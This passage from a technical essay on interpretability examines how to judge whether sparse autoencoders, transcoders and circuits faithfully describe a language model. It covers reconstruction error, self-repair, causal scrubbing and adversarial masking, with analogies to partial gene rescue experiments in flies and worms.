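In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating the full tables for a large layer would take an enormous amount of compute, but multiplying both tables by a random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In Olah's toy model, the penalty removed the false feature, although the ordinary features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly rotated.

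The method has weaknesses. A transcoder can learn barely active features with very large weights, which change the slopes a lot while adding little to some sparsity penalties. Olah reduced this problem by using a penalty closer to a count of active features. An exact match between the slopes may also be the wrong goal. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones that are by-products of the sharing. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would include interference in its description of the mechanism. He therefore recommends pushing the slopes closer together without expecting them to be equal. He has shown the benefit only in the toy model.

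It also matters where one measures the slopes. In the XOR network, the slope of the final answer with respect to $e$ is 1 when the expression is true, while the cross-layer transcoder's inactive layer 1 features give a slope of 0. Comparing slopes layer by layer would therefore expose the skipped step, but comparing only the slopes from the network's inputs to its answer might not. For example, when $a$ and $d$ are 1 and $b$ and $c$ are −1, the real network and the shortcut feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$ both have slopes of 1, −1, −1 and 1 with respect to $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

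### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

In a discussion of the cross-layer study, one researcher argued that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. On this view, the XOR example is incomplete until someone shows an input on which the transcoder and the network disagree. The researcher suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1.

For the hand-made shortcut with four extra features, such an input is easy to find. Set $a$ and $b$ to 0, $c$ to −1.5 and $d$ to 1.5. In the original network, $h$ is 2 and the other three neurons are 0, so the answer is 1. Each of the four shortcut features adds or subtracts the differences $a-b$ and $c-d$ and then subtracts 3, so all four are 0 here and the shortcut's answer is 0. The two networks disagree on this input even though they agree on all 16 original inputs. It isn't a sensible input for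 a logical expression, but people often want an explanation so that they can predict what a network will do in unusual conditions.

The researchers welcomed the suggestion, but replied that being faithful to a mechanism is a stronger requirement than predicting well on new inputs. For example, two networks might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The critic accepted this definition of "faithful", but still cared only about differences that lead to wrong predictions.

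Part of the disagreement disappears if predictions include what happens when someone changes the network. For example, the shortcut wrongly predicts the effect of setting $e$ to 0 in the XOR network, even on the original 16 inputs.

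## Partial recovery and the error left over

A wrong decomposition can restore nearly all of a network's performance, but most splices restore only part of it, and researchers then have to work out why. Geneticists have the same problem when an added gene only partly repairs a mutant. They can often identify the cause with a further experiment, because the possible causes would produce different results.

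### A fly gene that rescued some traits more than others

In *The Microtubule Regulatory Protein Stathmin Is Required to Maintain the Integrity of Axonal Microtubules*, Duncan, Lytle and colleagues (2013) studied *stathmin*, a gene that fruit flies need to maintain microtubules, the tracks along which nerve cells transport material. In one mutant strain, a piece of foreign DNA in the gene almost silences it. Material clogs the larvae's nerve fibres, and many larvae crawl abnormally. The adults die early and have seizures when shaken.

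The researchers added a fly *stathmin* gene to some mutants and the human version to others. They cut the foreign DNA out of a third group.

| Flies | Clogs per 50 micrometres of nerve fibre | Average adult lifespan (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.57 | 77.5 |
| Mutant | 13.55 | 46.6 |
| Mutant with added fly gene | 6.79 | 68.5 |
| Mutant with added human gene | 3.92 | Not given |
| Mutant with foreign DNA removed | 0.91 | 74.6 |

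The amount of recovery from the added fly gene depended on what was measured. The gene closed 52 per cent of the gap between mutant and normal flies in clogs and 71 per cent of the gap in lifespan. It also cut the share of 42-day-old flies that had seizures from 75.8 to 5.8 per cent, a recovery of about 92 per cent.

Cutting out the foreign DNA returned every trait to normal, so the insertion must have caused all the defects. The incomplete recovery in the other groups must therefore come from the added genes. Duncan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Flies make four forms of the stathmin protein, but the added fly gene makes only one. Also, another gene's switch controlled both added genes and may have turned them on in the wrong places or at the wrong times.

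The added gene also only partly rescued a second mutant strain. It fixed the larvae's paralysis and clogs, but the flies still died before adulthood. The researchers concluded that the cause in this strain was probably a separate lethal mutation on the same chromosome, which no version of *stathmin* could repair.

### Finding the cause of a partial rescue

Researchers who attribute a partial rescue to too little gene product need to test that explanation. *The Drosophila maternal-effect gene abnormal oocyte (ao) does not repress histone gene expression* describes an added gene that produced only 20 per cent of the normal amount of RNA, the intermediate from which cells make protein, yet completely prevented the deaths that the mutation causes. To show that the amount is the problem, researchers have to raise it and see whether the rescue improves.

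The product may also be plentiful in some cells and absent from others. Worms often lose added DNA when a cell divides, so one animal can be a mosaic of cells with and without the gene. If the DNA carries a fluorescent marker, researchers can compare which cells kept it with which traits were restored. *Membrane Fluidity Is Regulated Cell Nonautonomously by Caenorhabditis elegans PAQR-2* reports that mutants lacking the gene *paqr-2* tolerated glucose again if either their skin or the cells around the gonad had a working copy. In such an experiment, a rescue that works in half of the animals may be complete in those that kept the gene in the right cells.

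The amount can differ between tissues too. In *The C. elegans VAPB homolog VPR-1 is a permissive signal for gonad development*, added DNA cured the sterility of mutant worms, but the worms probably silenced part of it in the cells that make eggs. Offspring that didn't inherit the DNA were sterile, because their mothers put too little of the gene's RNA into the eggs to make up for the missing DNA.

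If the added gene makes the wrong form of the protein, more of it won't help. The fly muscle gene *wupA* makes many forms of its protein, and *The haplolethality paradox of the wupA gene in Drosophila* describes adding them one at a time. Two forms partly rescued one mutant, restoring the position of the wings in about a quarter of adults but not the ability to fly. No other form rescued any mutant, but two larger duplicated stretches of chromosome rescued all eight mutants tested. In *Zasp52 in Drosophila melanogaster indirect flight muscles can serve as a model system*, one form of a muscle protein restored the width of the muscle's contracting units but not their alignment, and the flies still couldn't fly.

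A piece of DNA that contains a whole gene may still lack some of the DNA that controls it. *A genome-wide resource for the analysis of protein localisation in Drosophila* reports that 31 of 46 large pieces of DNA rescued the corresponding mutants. Ten of the 15 failures involved genes that regulate development, and such genes often have distant control sequences. One has control sequences more than 80,000 DNA letters away, which the added piece may not have included.

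A trait can have several causes. *Inter-Species Rescue of Mutant Phenotype* describes flies with reduced activity in two genes that affect the heart. Their heart defects were worse than those of flies with only one of the genes reduced, and rescue succeeded for only one of the two genes. Restoring the genes separately and then together shows how much each contributes.

### Missing features and weak features

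Partial recovery in a splice test also has several possible explanations. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists some for SAEs: researchers may be bad at training them, the SAEs may need more active features, part of the signal may be too dense for a sparse code, or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong. Distinguishing these explanations takes measurements beyond the splice score.

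The decomposition may lack parts that the network needs. If so, a larger dictionary, or one trained on more relevant text, should reduce the shortfall, and the new features should be active where the old reconstruction failed. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) checks SAEs trained on web text for patterns in the error that the existing features could have captured by changing when they were active. The clearest cases came from computer code, where features that respond to formatting in web text were responding to blank space.

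However, a feature missing from the dictionary may not show up in the error. The same work shows mathematically that if a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, an optimal dictionary that contains "dog" has to mix the labrador direction into the dog feature. A researcher who searched the error for labradors might then find nothing, even though the dictionary has no separate feature for them.

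Another possibility is that the SAE has the right features but gives them too little strength. This is called shrinkage, and the usual sparsity penalty causes it. Suppose that a signal contains one feature with a true strength of $a$, and the SAE gives it a strength of $s$. If the feature's direction has length 1, training minimises

$$(a-s)^2 + \lambda s,$$

which is smallest at $s = a - \lambda/2$ (or at zero, if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$). With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 2 shrinks to 1.8, a loss of 10 per cent. A feature of strength 0.3 shrinks to 0.1, losing two thirds of its strength, and a feature of strength 0.15 disappears.

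Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with $\gamma$, which compares the size of the reconstructions with the size they should have. $\gamma$ is 1 when there is no bias and less than 1 when the reconstructions are too small. Ordinary SAEs had values below 1, and a larger penalty made the shrinkage worse.

The obvious test is to multiply the feature strengths by a correction factor and repeat the splice. If performance recovers with the same features active, their low strengths caused the loss. If it doesn't, the penalty could still be the cause, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that rescaling didn't fully restore performance.

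The Gated SAE decides whether a feature is active in one step and estimates its strength in another, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first step. This design brought $\gamma$ close to 1, and Gated SAEs reconstructed the signal about as well as ordinary SAEs with about half as many active features. Some of the shortfall in ordinary SAEs therefore came from the training method and not from a lack of available features.

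### Recovery on some inputs but not others

A splice may fail on a few inputs and work on the rest. Listing the increase in loss at each position will reveal this. If the failures cluster in a particular language, subject or type of text, the researcher can test the decomposition separately on that material.

Such failures can persist as dictionaries grow. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes for Gemma-2-9B on the same tokens. Larger SAEs made smaller errors overall, but mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The size of the errors was also systematic. Depending on the SAE, a linear function of the original activation explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in the squared length of the error.

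### Errors that grow between layers

When a researcher replaces several layers, comparing the clean-input and error-propagating tests shows whether errors are compounding. If a reconstruction is accurate in the clean-input test but not in the error-propagating test, the error comes from inputs altered by earlier reconstructions. If it is inaccurate in both, some of the error comes from the reconstruction itself.

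A simplified model shows how much this matters. Let each reconstruction add an error of size 1, and let each layer multiply the error it receives by $g$:

$$e_{\ell+1} = g\,e_\ell + 1.$$

The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLPs. If all 17 are replaced, the total error is 17 when $g = 1$, about 106 when $g = 1.2$, and 4.9 when $g = 0.8$. The same reconstructions could therefore ruin the network or leave it usable, depending on whether the layers amplify or reduce the errors.

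Errors can compound across layers, and unfamiliar inputs can make this worse because each layer may add a larger error. Ameisen and colleagues also saw discrepancies compound when they disturbed features in a replacement model and compared the effects with those in the original network. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate over the layers, but their magnitude could become badly wrong. The problem was worse in larger dictionaries, so adding features doesn't necessarily fix it.

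### Repair by the later layers

The host network can also reduce the effect of a bad reconstruction. Ablation experiments support this, since they often do less damage than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and can teach it to keep backups.

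Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token (the number that the network converts into a probability). If no later component changed, removing the head would change the logit by the same amount. They therefore define

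$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

On ordinary text, self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Part of the self-repair came from sparse sets of neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write and had less to erase when the head was missing.

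Possibly 30 per cent of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division makes everything that remains larger. If $S$ is the size before the removal and $S'$ the size after it, then for a head with no later attention or MLP layers,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

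Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is then $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, although no other component has compensated for the head. Normalisation can hide shrinkage in the same way. If an SAE reconstructs the whole residual stream in the right direction but 10 per cent too small, the next layer divides by the smaller size and receives almost the same input.

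The most recent explanation is that much of the apparent repair exists before the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested four language models on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They set the core to different "doses" of its normal signal. A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, 0 sets the core to the midpoint between its values on a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 sets it to its value on the counterpart.

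If a later component were a backup that switched on when the signal failed, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ here is a slope, unrelated to the measure of shrinkage. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later components. In 52 of these it was negative, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights, because they push against the core's signal in the intact model. Weakening the core also weakens this opposition. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

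Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the effects of two new doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies measured different components on different text. The components also came from a list selected for its connection to words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may not be as high elsewhere.

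Counterweights and backups in later layers can affect the results of replacement tests. Suppose the core adds 10 to the gap between the right and wrong answers, and a counterweight subtracts 4, leaving 6. If a reconstruction keeps 80 per cent of the core's signal and the counterweight shrinks in proportion, the gap becomes $8 - 3.2 = 4.8$. The gap has fallen by 1.2, less than the 2 lost from the core, but it is still 80 per cent of its original size, so a score based on that share is accurate. If a backup switched on, it could bring the gap back to 6 and hide the missing signal completely.

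A researcher can test whether later components compensate for a reconstruction's error by holding their outputs at the values from the intact run. If the network containing the reconstruction then performs much worse, the later components had been compensating. Mixing the original signal with the reconstruction in several proportions would help distinguish components whose contribution changes steadily from backup components that switch on at some point.

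### Training the host to fit the reconstruction

Some researchers deliberately change the host model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that keeps a trained SAE fixed and fine-tunes the language model around it with small corrections to its weights. This reduced the increase in loss caused by splicing in the SAE by 30 to 55 per cent. On Gemma-2-2B, it was also 3 to 20 times faster than reaching the same loss by training an SAE on the model's final output.

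Fine-tuning the host model around the SAE makes the spliced model more useful, but the SAE describes the original activations no better than before. Similarly, if yeast with a human gene that barely worked grew well after many generations of breeding, the yeast might have adapted to the gene. A geneticist could check by moving the gene back into the original strain. A researcher can likewise put the SAE back into the original model, where the gain from fine-tuning the host disappears. Researchers who want to use the adapted model can treat it as the network to explain, but they then need to test the SAE on that model's activations.

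Fine-tuning the SAE instead leaves the host alone, but the gain doesn't necessarily come from better features. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compares a short fine-tuning run with adding a small trained correction after an unchanged SAE. One version of the correction is

$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's output and $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices. It gave roughly 60 per cent of the improvement in loss that fine-tuning gave. Adding the correction to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned brought little further benefit, so the two methods probably fix many of the same errors. Since the correction doesn't change which features are active, much of the improvement may come from adjusting the reconstruction as a whole.

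### Whether SAE errors are worse than noise

The error term can also provide evidence about what a decomposition lacks. In 2024, Gurnee tested whether the errors of SAEs for GPT-2 small behaved like random noise by replacing an activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. The SAE reconstructions raised the loss two to four times as much as the random vectors did, which suggested that the SAEs were systematically losing information that the network needed.

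According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found that the effect disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. A likely reason is that an error in a completely random direction is mostly harmless. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so if later layers responded to only 100 of them, an average of 13 per cent of a random error's squared length would fall in those 100. SAE errors seem to lie more in the directions along which real activations vary, but they don't seem especially harmful compared with other changes in those directions.

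Reconstruction error can improve a network's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a reconstruction that gave a lower loss than the original activations. The researchers split the error into a part along the gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the loss most, and a part perpendicular to it. Almost all of the error was perpendicular, and adding that part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33.

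They conclude that the SAE improved predictions by removing this part of the signal. A very small change perpendicular to the gradient should barely affect the loss, so this change was evidently too large for the gradient to predict its effect. In a test of completeness, the improvement still counts as a discrepancy, because the original network used the signal that the SAE removed, even if it would have predicted better without it.

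### Predictable error and the rest

Engels and colleagues also asked how much of the error is in principle easy to describe. They trained a linear map $b$ to predict the error vector from the original activation $x$, and split the error into

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{b\,x}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - b\,x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

The linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The researchers checked that the map wasn't mostly undoing shrinkage. They think the linear error contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while much of the nonlinear error is something else.

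The way the errors change with dictionary size supports this. For SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-9B with about 60 active features, a curve fitted to the share of variance left unexplained was

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of features in the dictionary. On this curve, about 31 per cent is unexplained with 16,000 features and 22 per cent with a million. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6 per cent. The nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2 per cent whatever the size, so the improvement came almost entirely from the linear part. These figures are for variance in the activations, and the prediction for larger dictionaries assumes that the trend continues.

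New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error did worse than those trained on the linear error, and their features were harder to interpret. But the nonlinear error can't be dismissed as noise, because each part of the error, when added back separately, affected the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Choosing better feature strengths for each input reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more, so a different decomposition can describe at least some of the information in it.

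*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) adds evidence that the boundary depends on the training text. SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. The general-purpose SAEs had missed linear structure that an SAE could learn. A researcher who finds a large linear error should therefore try more relevant training data before concluding that the signal can't be split into sparse features.

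A decomposition that leaves less reconstruction error doesn't necessarily give a better account of how its features work together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in a small Gemma model on three tasks. It measures how poorly the effects of individual features explain the effect of changing several at once. This measure correlated with errors in predicting the direction of the combined effect (0.27 to 0.43), while the SAEs' reconstruction error barely did (−0.11 to −0.01).

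### Error nodes and the two graph scores

Ameisen and colleagues include the error in their explanation. For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction appears as an error node. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the decomposition doesn't explain what produces the errors.

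The error nodes make the replacement model's output match the original exactly, but the match is no evidence for the decomposition, since $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$ even if $\hat{y}$ is zero or random. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to approximating a curve near one point. The approximation is exact at that point but may become inaccurate as soon as someone changes the input or a feature.

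Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes, when all of it is traced back to its sources. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct incoming influence that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. A path that starts at an error node adds nothing to the replacement score, but its later steps still count toward the completeness score.

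For one example prompt, with 10 million features in each case, the scores were:

| Decomposition | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so at a typical step the two decompositions leave about the same share unexplained. The replacement scores differ mainly because paths in the per-layer graph have more steps. Suppose 20 per cent of every node's input comes from error nodes. The completeness score is then 0.80 however long the paths are, but the replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for paths with two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ for paths with four. On a different prompt, the average path lengths were 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores in the table to those powers gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close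 to the actual replacement scores.

A higher replacement score does not always mean a more accurate explanation. A cross-layer transcoder shortens paths by merging steps, and if the original network used those steps, leaving them out raises the score even though it makes the explanation less accurate.

Both scores also leave out anything the graph holds fixed. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why attention selected that word, because the attention patterns are fixed in advance. This gap produces no error nodes, so it doesn't lower either score.

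At other times the error nodes make the gap in the decomposition obvious. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for a macro that searches files for passwords. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features related to refusal, because almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes. The prompt was unlike the transcoder's usual training text, which may explain the poor reconstruction. With the error nodes included, the replacement model still matched the original model's output exactly.

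## Tests that go beyond a single replacement

A replacement test compares a network with its decomposition in only one configuration, usually on ordinary text. Stricter tests also change conditions such as the input or which parts are present, and check whether the decomposition still matches the network.

| Test | What the researcher does | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
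| Subset removal | Removes the same parts from the decomposition and the network | A missing backup | Omitted parts that cancel each other |
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations that a hypothesis calls interchangeable | Information that the hypothesis leaves out | Errors that cancel in the average loss |
| Adversarial ablation | Searches for the most harmful mixture of parts marked unimportant | Lookup tables and cancelling parts | One part that combines several mechanisms |
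| Perturbation agreement | Makes the same change inside the network and the replacement model | Skipped or invented steps | Mechanisms that the change doesn't affect |
| New inputs | Uses data unlike the training data | Rules that hold only on the training data | A wrong mechanism that is also right on the new data |

### Removing the same parts from both

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The network gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components that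 together perform a task.

Wang and colleagues ran a test much like a replacement test. To run the circuit by itself, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but mention three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated. They call the circuit faithful if it still performs the task as well as the whole network, which is a weaker property than mechanistic faithfulness.

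Their completeness criterion is stricter. It requires the circuit and the network to respond alike when a researcher removes any subset of the circuit from both. If $M$ is the network, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the performance on the task, the requirement is

$$F(C\setminus K) \approx F(M\setminus K) \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C.$$

When $K$ is empty, this is the ordinary test of whether the circuit can do the task alone.

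Suppose a network has two paths, P1 and P2, and either alone is enough to produce the right answer, as in a logical OR. One researcher proposes a circuit with only P1, and another proposes a circuit with both.

| Removed from circuit and network | Circuit with P1 only | Circuit with P1 and P2 | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right | Right |
| P1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| P2 | Not in this circuit | Right | Right |
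| P1 and P2 | Not in this circuit | Wrong | Wrong |

The circuit with one path passes the replacement test because it gives the right answer on its own, but it fails the completeness test because removing P1 breaks the circuit, while the network still works through P2. The circuit with both paths matches the network in every row.

If researchers remove the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, other heads that don't normally do this take over. Wang and colleagues included these backup heads in their circuit. This circuit did much better on their criteria than a simpler one that could also perform the task, but it still failed the most demanding tests.

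A large circuit has too many subsets to check them all. A circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million, and each additional part doubles the number. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, warn that testing only a sample of subsets may be unreliable. They instead remove the whole circuit from the network and see whether performance collapses, which takes less computation. In the example, the network still works without P1, so this check also shows that the one-path circuit is incomplete.

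The removal check takes less compute than the replacement test, but it can miss gaps in a circuit that the replacement test would catch. Suppose a task needs two steps, as in a logical AND, and a circuit contains only one of them. Removing that step ruins the network's performance, so the circuit passes the removal check even though it can't do the task alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that passes the replacement test needs every input to each AND but only one input to each OR, and that the reverse is true for the removal check. A researcher who wants to find all the parts therefore has to run both tests.

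Most methods for finding circuits start with an intact network and damage one connection at a time. They tend to miss redundant paths because the network works without any one of them. Starting with a damaged network and repairing one connection at a time reveals redundant paths, since repairing any one of them restores the answer, but it tends to miss steps that only work together. Chen and colleagues combined the two searches to classify connections in GPT-2 small on the name task. Removing one connection classified as part of an OR, where either input is enough, changed the output very little, whereas removing one from an AND, where both inputs are needed, did about as much damage as removing two. The classification is reliable only if both searches keep a similar number of connections.

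Subset removal is easy to define for attention heads because the same heads exist in the circuit and the network. An SAE feature has no separate counterpart in the network, but a researcher can subtract the feature's contribution from both the original activation and the reconstruction. If the original network then performs much better than the network with the reconstruction spliced in, the error term probably contains information that can substitute for the missing feature.

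### Omitted parts that cancel

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that the formal completeness criterion doesn't always match what people mean by completeness. For example, removing a part from a circuit that fails the criterion can make it pass.

For example, three parts might add 4, 3 and −3 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the first part also scores 4, and removing that part leaves a score of 0 in both the circuit and the network. The circuit therefore counts as complete under the criterion, although it leaves out two active parts. Adding the second part, which does affect the network, raises the circuit's score to 7, so the circuit then fails the criterion.

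A lookup table can pass for the same reason. In the earlier example of a network that computes $2a+3b$, the piece made up for the input $(1,1)$ gives the correct output of 5. The other two pieces contribute 7 and −7, so they cancel. If the researcher removes the made-up piece from both the explanation and the network, both give 0. Subset removal would accept the lookup table on this input because the test never removes one of the two omitted pieces without the other.

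### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

*Causal scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about what information each component carries. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component records only whether a number in the input is greater than 3. Then, when the number is 7, replacing the component's activation with the one it had on another input where the number was 5 should not affect the network's performance. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, replacing its activation with one from any other input should not affect performance either. The method makes these swaps throughout the network and measures the loss. If the loss rises, the network was using information that the hypothesis left out.

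The method can also test a formula that predicts a component's activation. The researcher writes the activation as the prediction plus an error and claims that only the prediction matters. For an SAE, this would mean keeping the reconstruction for the current input, $x$, and taking the error from a randomly chosen input, $x'$:

$$\hat{x} + (x' - \hat{x}').$$

One test replaces the decomposition's error with an error of a realistic size that contains no information about the current input. An ordinary splice deletes the error instead, which may change the typical size of the signal. If performance drops when the error is replaced, the original error may have contained information that the network needed.

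*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tries the method on small programs whose workings are known. One program added four digits in a particular order, and the researchers tested 24 hypotheses, each with a different order. The correct hypothesis gave a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 when the researchers shuffled the correct answers. Errors were generally larger for hypotheses that got more of the calculation wrong. Exchanging the first two digits added made no difference, because it leaves every intermediate sum unchanged.

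The same work also describes two blind spots. One is that swaps can improve some outputs and worsen others, leaving the average loss unchanged. Suppose a program should add a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis claims that the program ignores it. The researcher therefore replaces it with the last number from a random input:

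- Half of the time the number stays the same, so the answer is still wrong by 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 becomes 1, so the answer is wrong by 4.
- A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which corrects the program's mistake.

The average absolute error is $\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac14\times4+\tfrac14\times0 = 2$, the same as before. The hypothesis gets a perfect score for loss recovered, even though the program uses the last number.

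Looking at the loss on each input separately would reveal the problem. Squared error would also help here, because its average rises from 4 to 6.

The test also fails to detect hypotheses that are too vague. If one treats sorting a list as a single step, the test can't tell merge sort from selection sort. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that a researcher may even replace the calculation with a lookup table, because the method isn't meant to ensure that a hypothesis describes a mechanism.

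A reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that the method can still distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function. If the hypothesis lists the intermediate steps of one sorting algorithm, the test will fail on a network that uses another. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence for a decomposition if the researcher has said what each feature represents and which later features use it, because those claims permit more swaps that could make the test fail.

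Causal scrubbing usually chooses its swaps at random. A stricter version would look for the most harmful swap that the hypothesis allows.

### Searching for the worst mask

Bushnaq and colleagues use a search of this kind in their parameter decomposition. A simple test of their method keeps the pieces marked important for an input and removes the rest. They require more than this. If some pieces really are unimportant, the network should give nearly the same output with any combination of them present, absent or weakened. There are far too many combinations to try, so they look for a bad one as follows:

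1. A second network reads the original network's activations and gives each piece $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position.
2. The researchers pick a number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece and calculate a mask, $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$. A piece with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, a piece with importance 0.6 has a mask between 0.6 and 1, and a piece with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1.
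3. They multiply each piece by its mask and add the results to make new weight matrices. The remainder gets a mask too and always has an importance of 0.
4. They run the network with these weights and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original network's.
5. They calculate how a small change in each $r_c$ would affect the divergence and move every $r_c$ in the direction that increases it, keeping it between 0 and 1. Then they repeat steps 3 to 5.

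If every $r_c$ is 1, the weights are those of the original network. If every $r_c$ is 0, each piece is scaled by its importance, as in one of the simple tests. A decomposition can do well at both extremes and fail badly in between.

The lookup table for $2a+3b$ does exactly that. On the input $(1,1)$, only the piece made up for this input has an importance of 1, so the output is

$$5 + 7r_2 - 7r_3,$$

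where $r_2$ belongs to the other made-up piece and $r_3$ to the remainder. The output is correct if $r_2$ and $r_3$ are both 0 or both 1, but wrong whenever they differ. The search separates the cancelling pieces, which subset removal left together.

Bushnaq and colleagues want this property because it lets them combine explanations of different inputs. Suppose the pieces in set $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. If the unimportant pieces are harmless in any combination, the two sets together should give the right output on both inputs. A researcher could then build an explanation of the whole network from explanations of individual inputs. With the lookup table, adding the explanation of one input invalidates the explanation of the other.

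They also show that a simple test can mislead in a real network. Their small transformer correctly predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. When they removed five pieces from one attention layer of the original network at the last position, the probability fell to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from their explanation lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks. But when they used the importances as masks, the explanation without these pieces still gave the bracket a probability of almost 1, so a researcher would have concluded that the pieces didn't matter.

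Using the importances as masks also produced an explanation with only 14 pieces, which predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training directly for the simple test could produce an almost perfect score. This is likely because the second network chooses the pieces separately for each input, so its choice can supply much of the answer.

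### How much robustness is enough

The full decomposition resists a short search but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on 128 passages of 512 tokens:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original network |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even 0.83 is a large difference, though the text the network wrote under such masks wasn't complete nonsense. A network that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked network does much worse than that because it gives high probability to wrong tokens. All of this damage comes from changing material that the decomposition treats as not fully needed.

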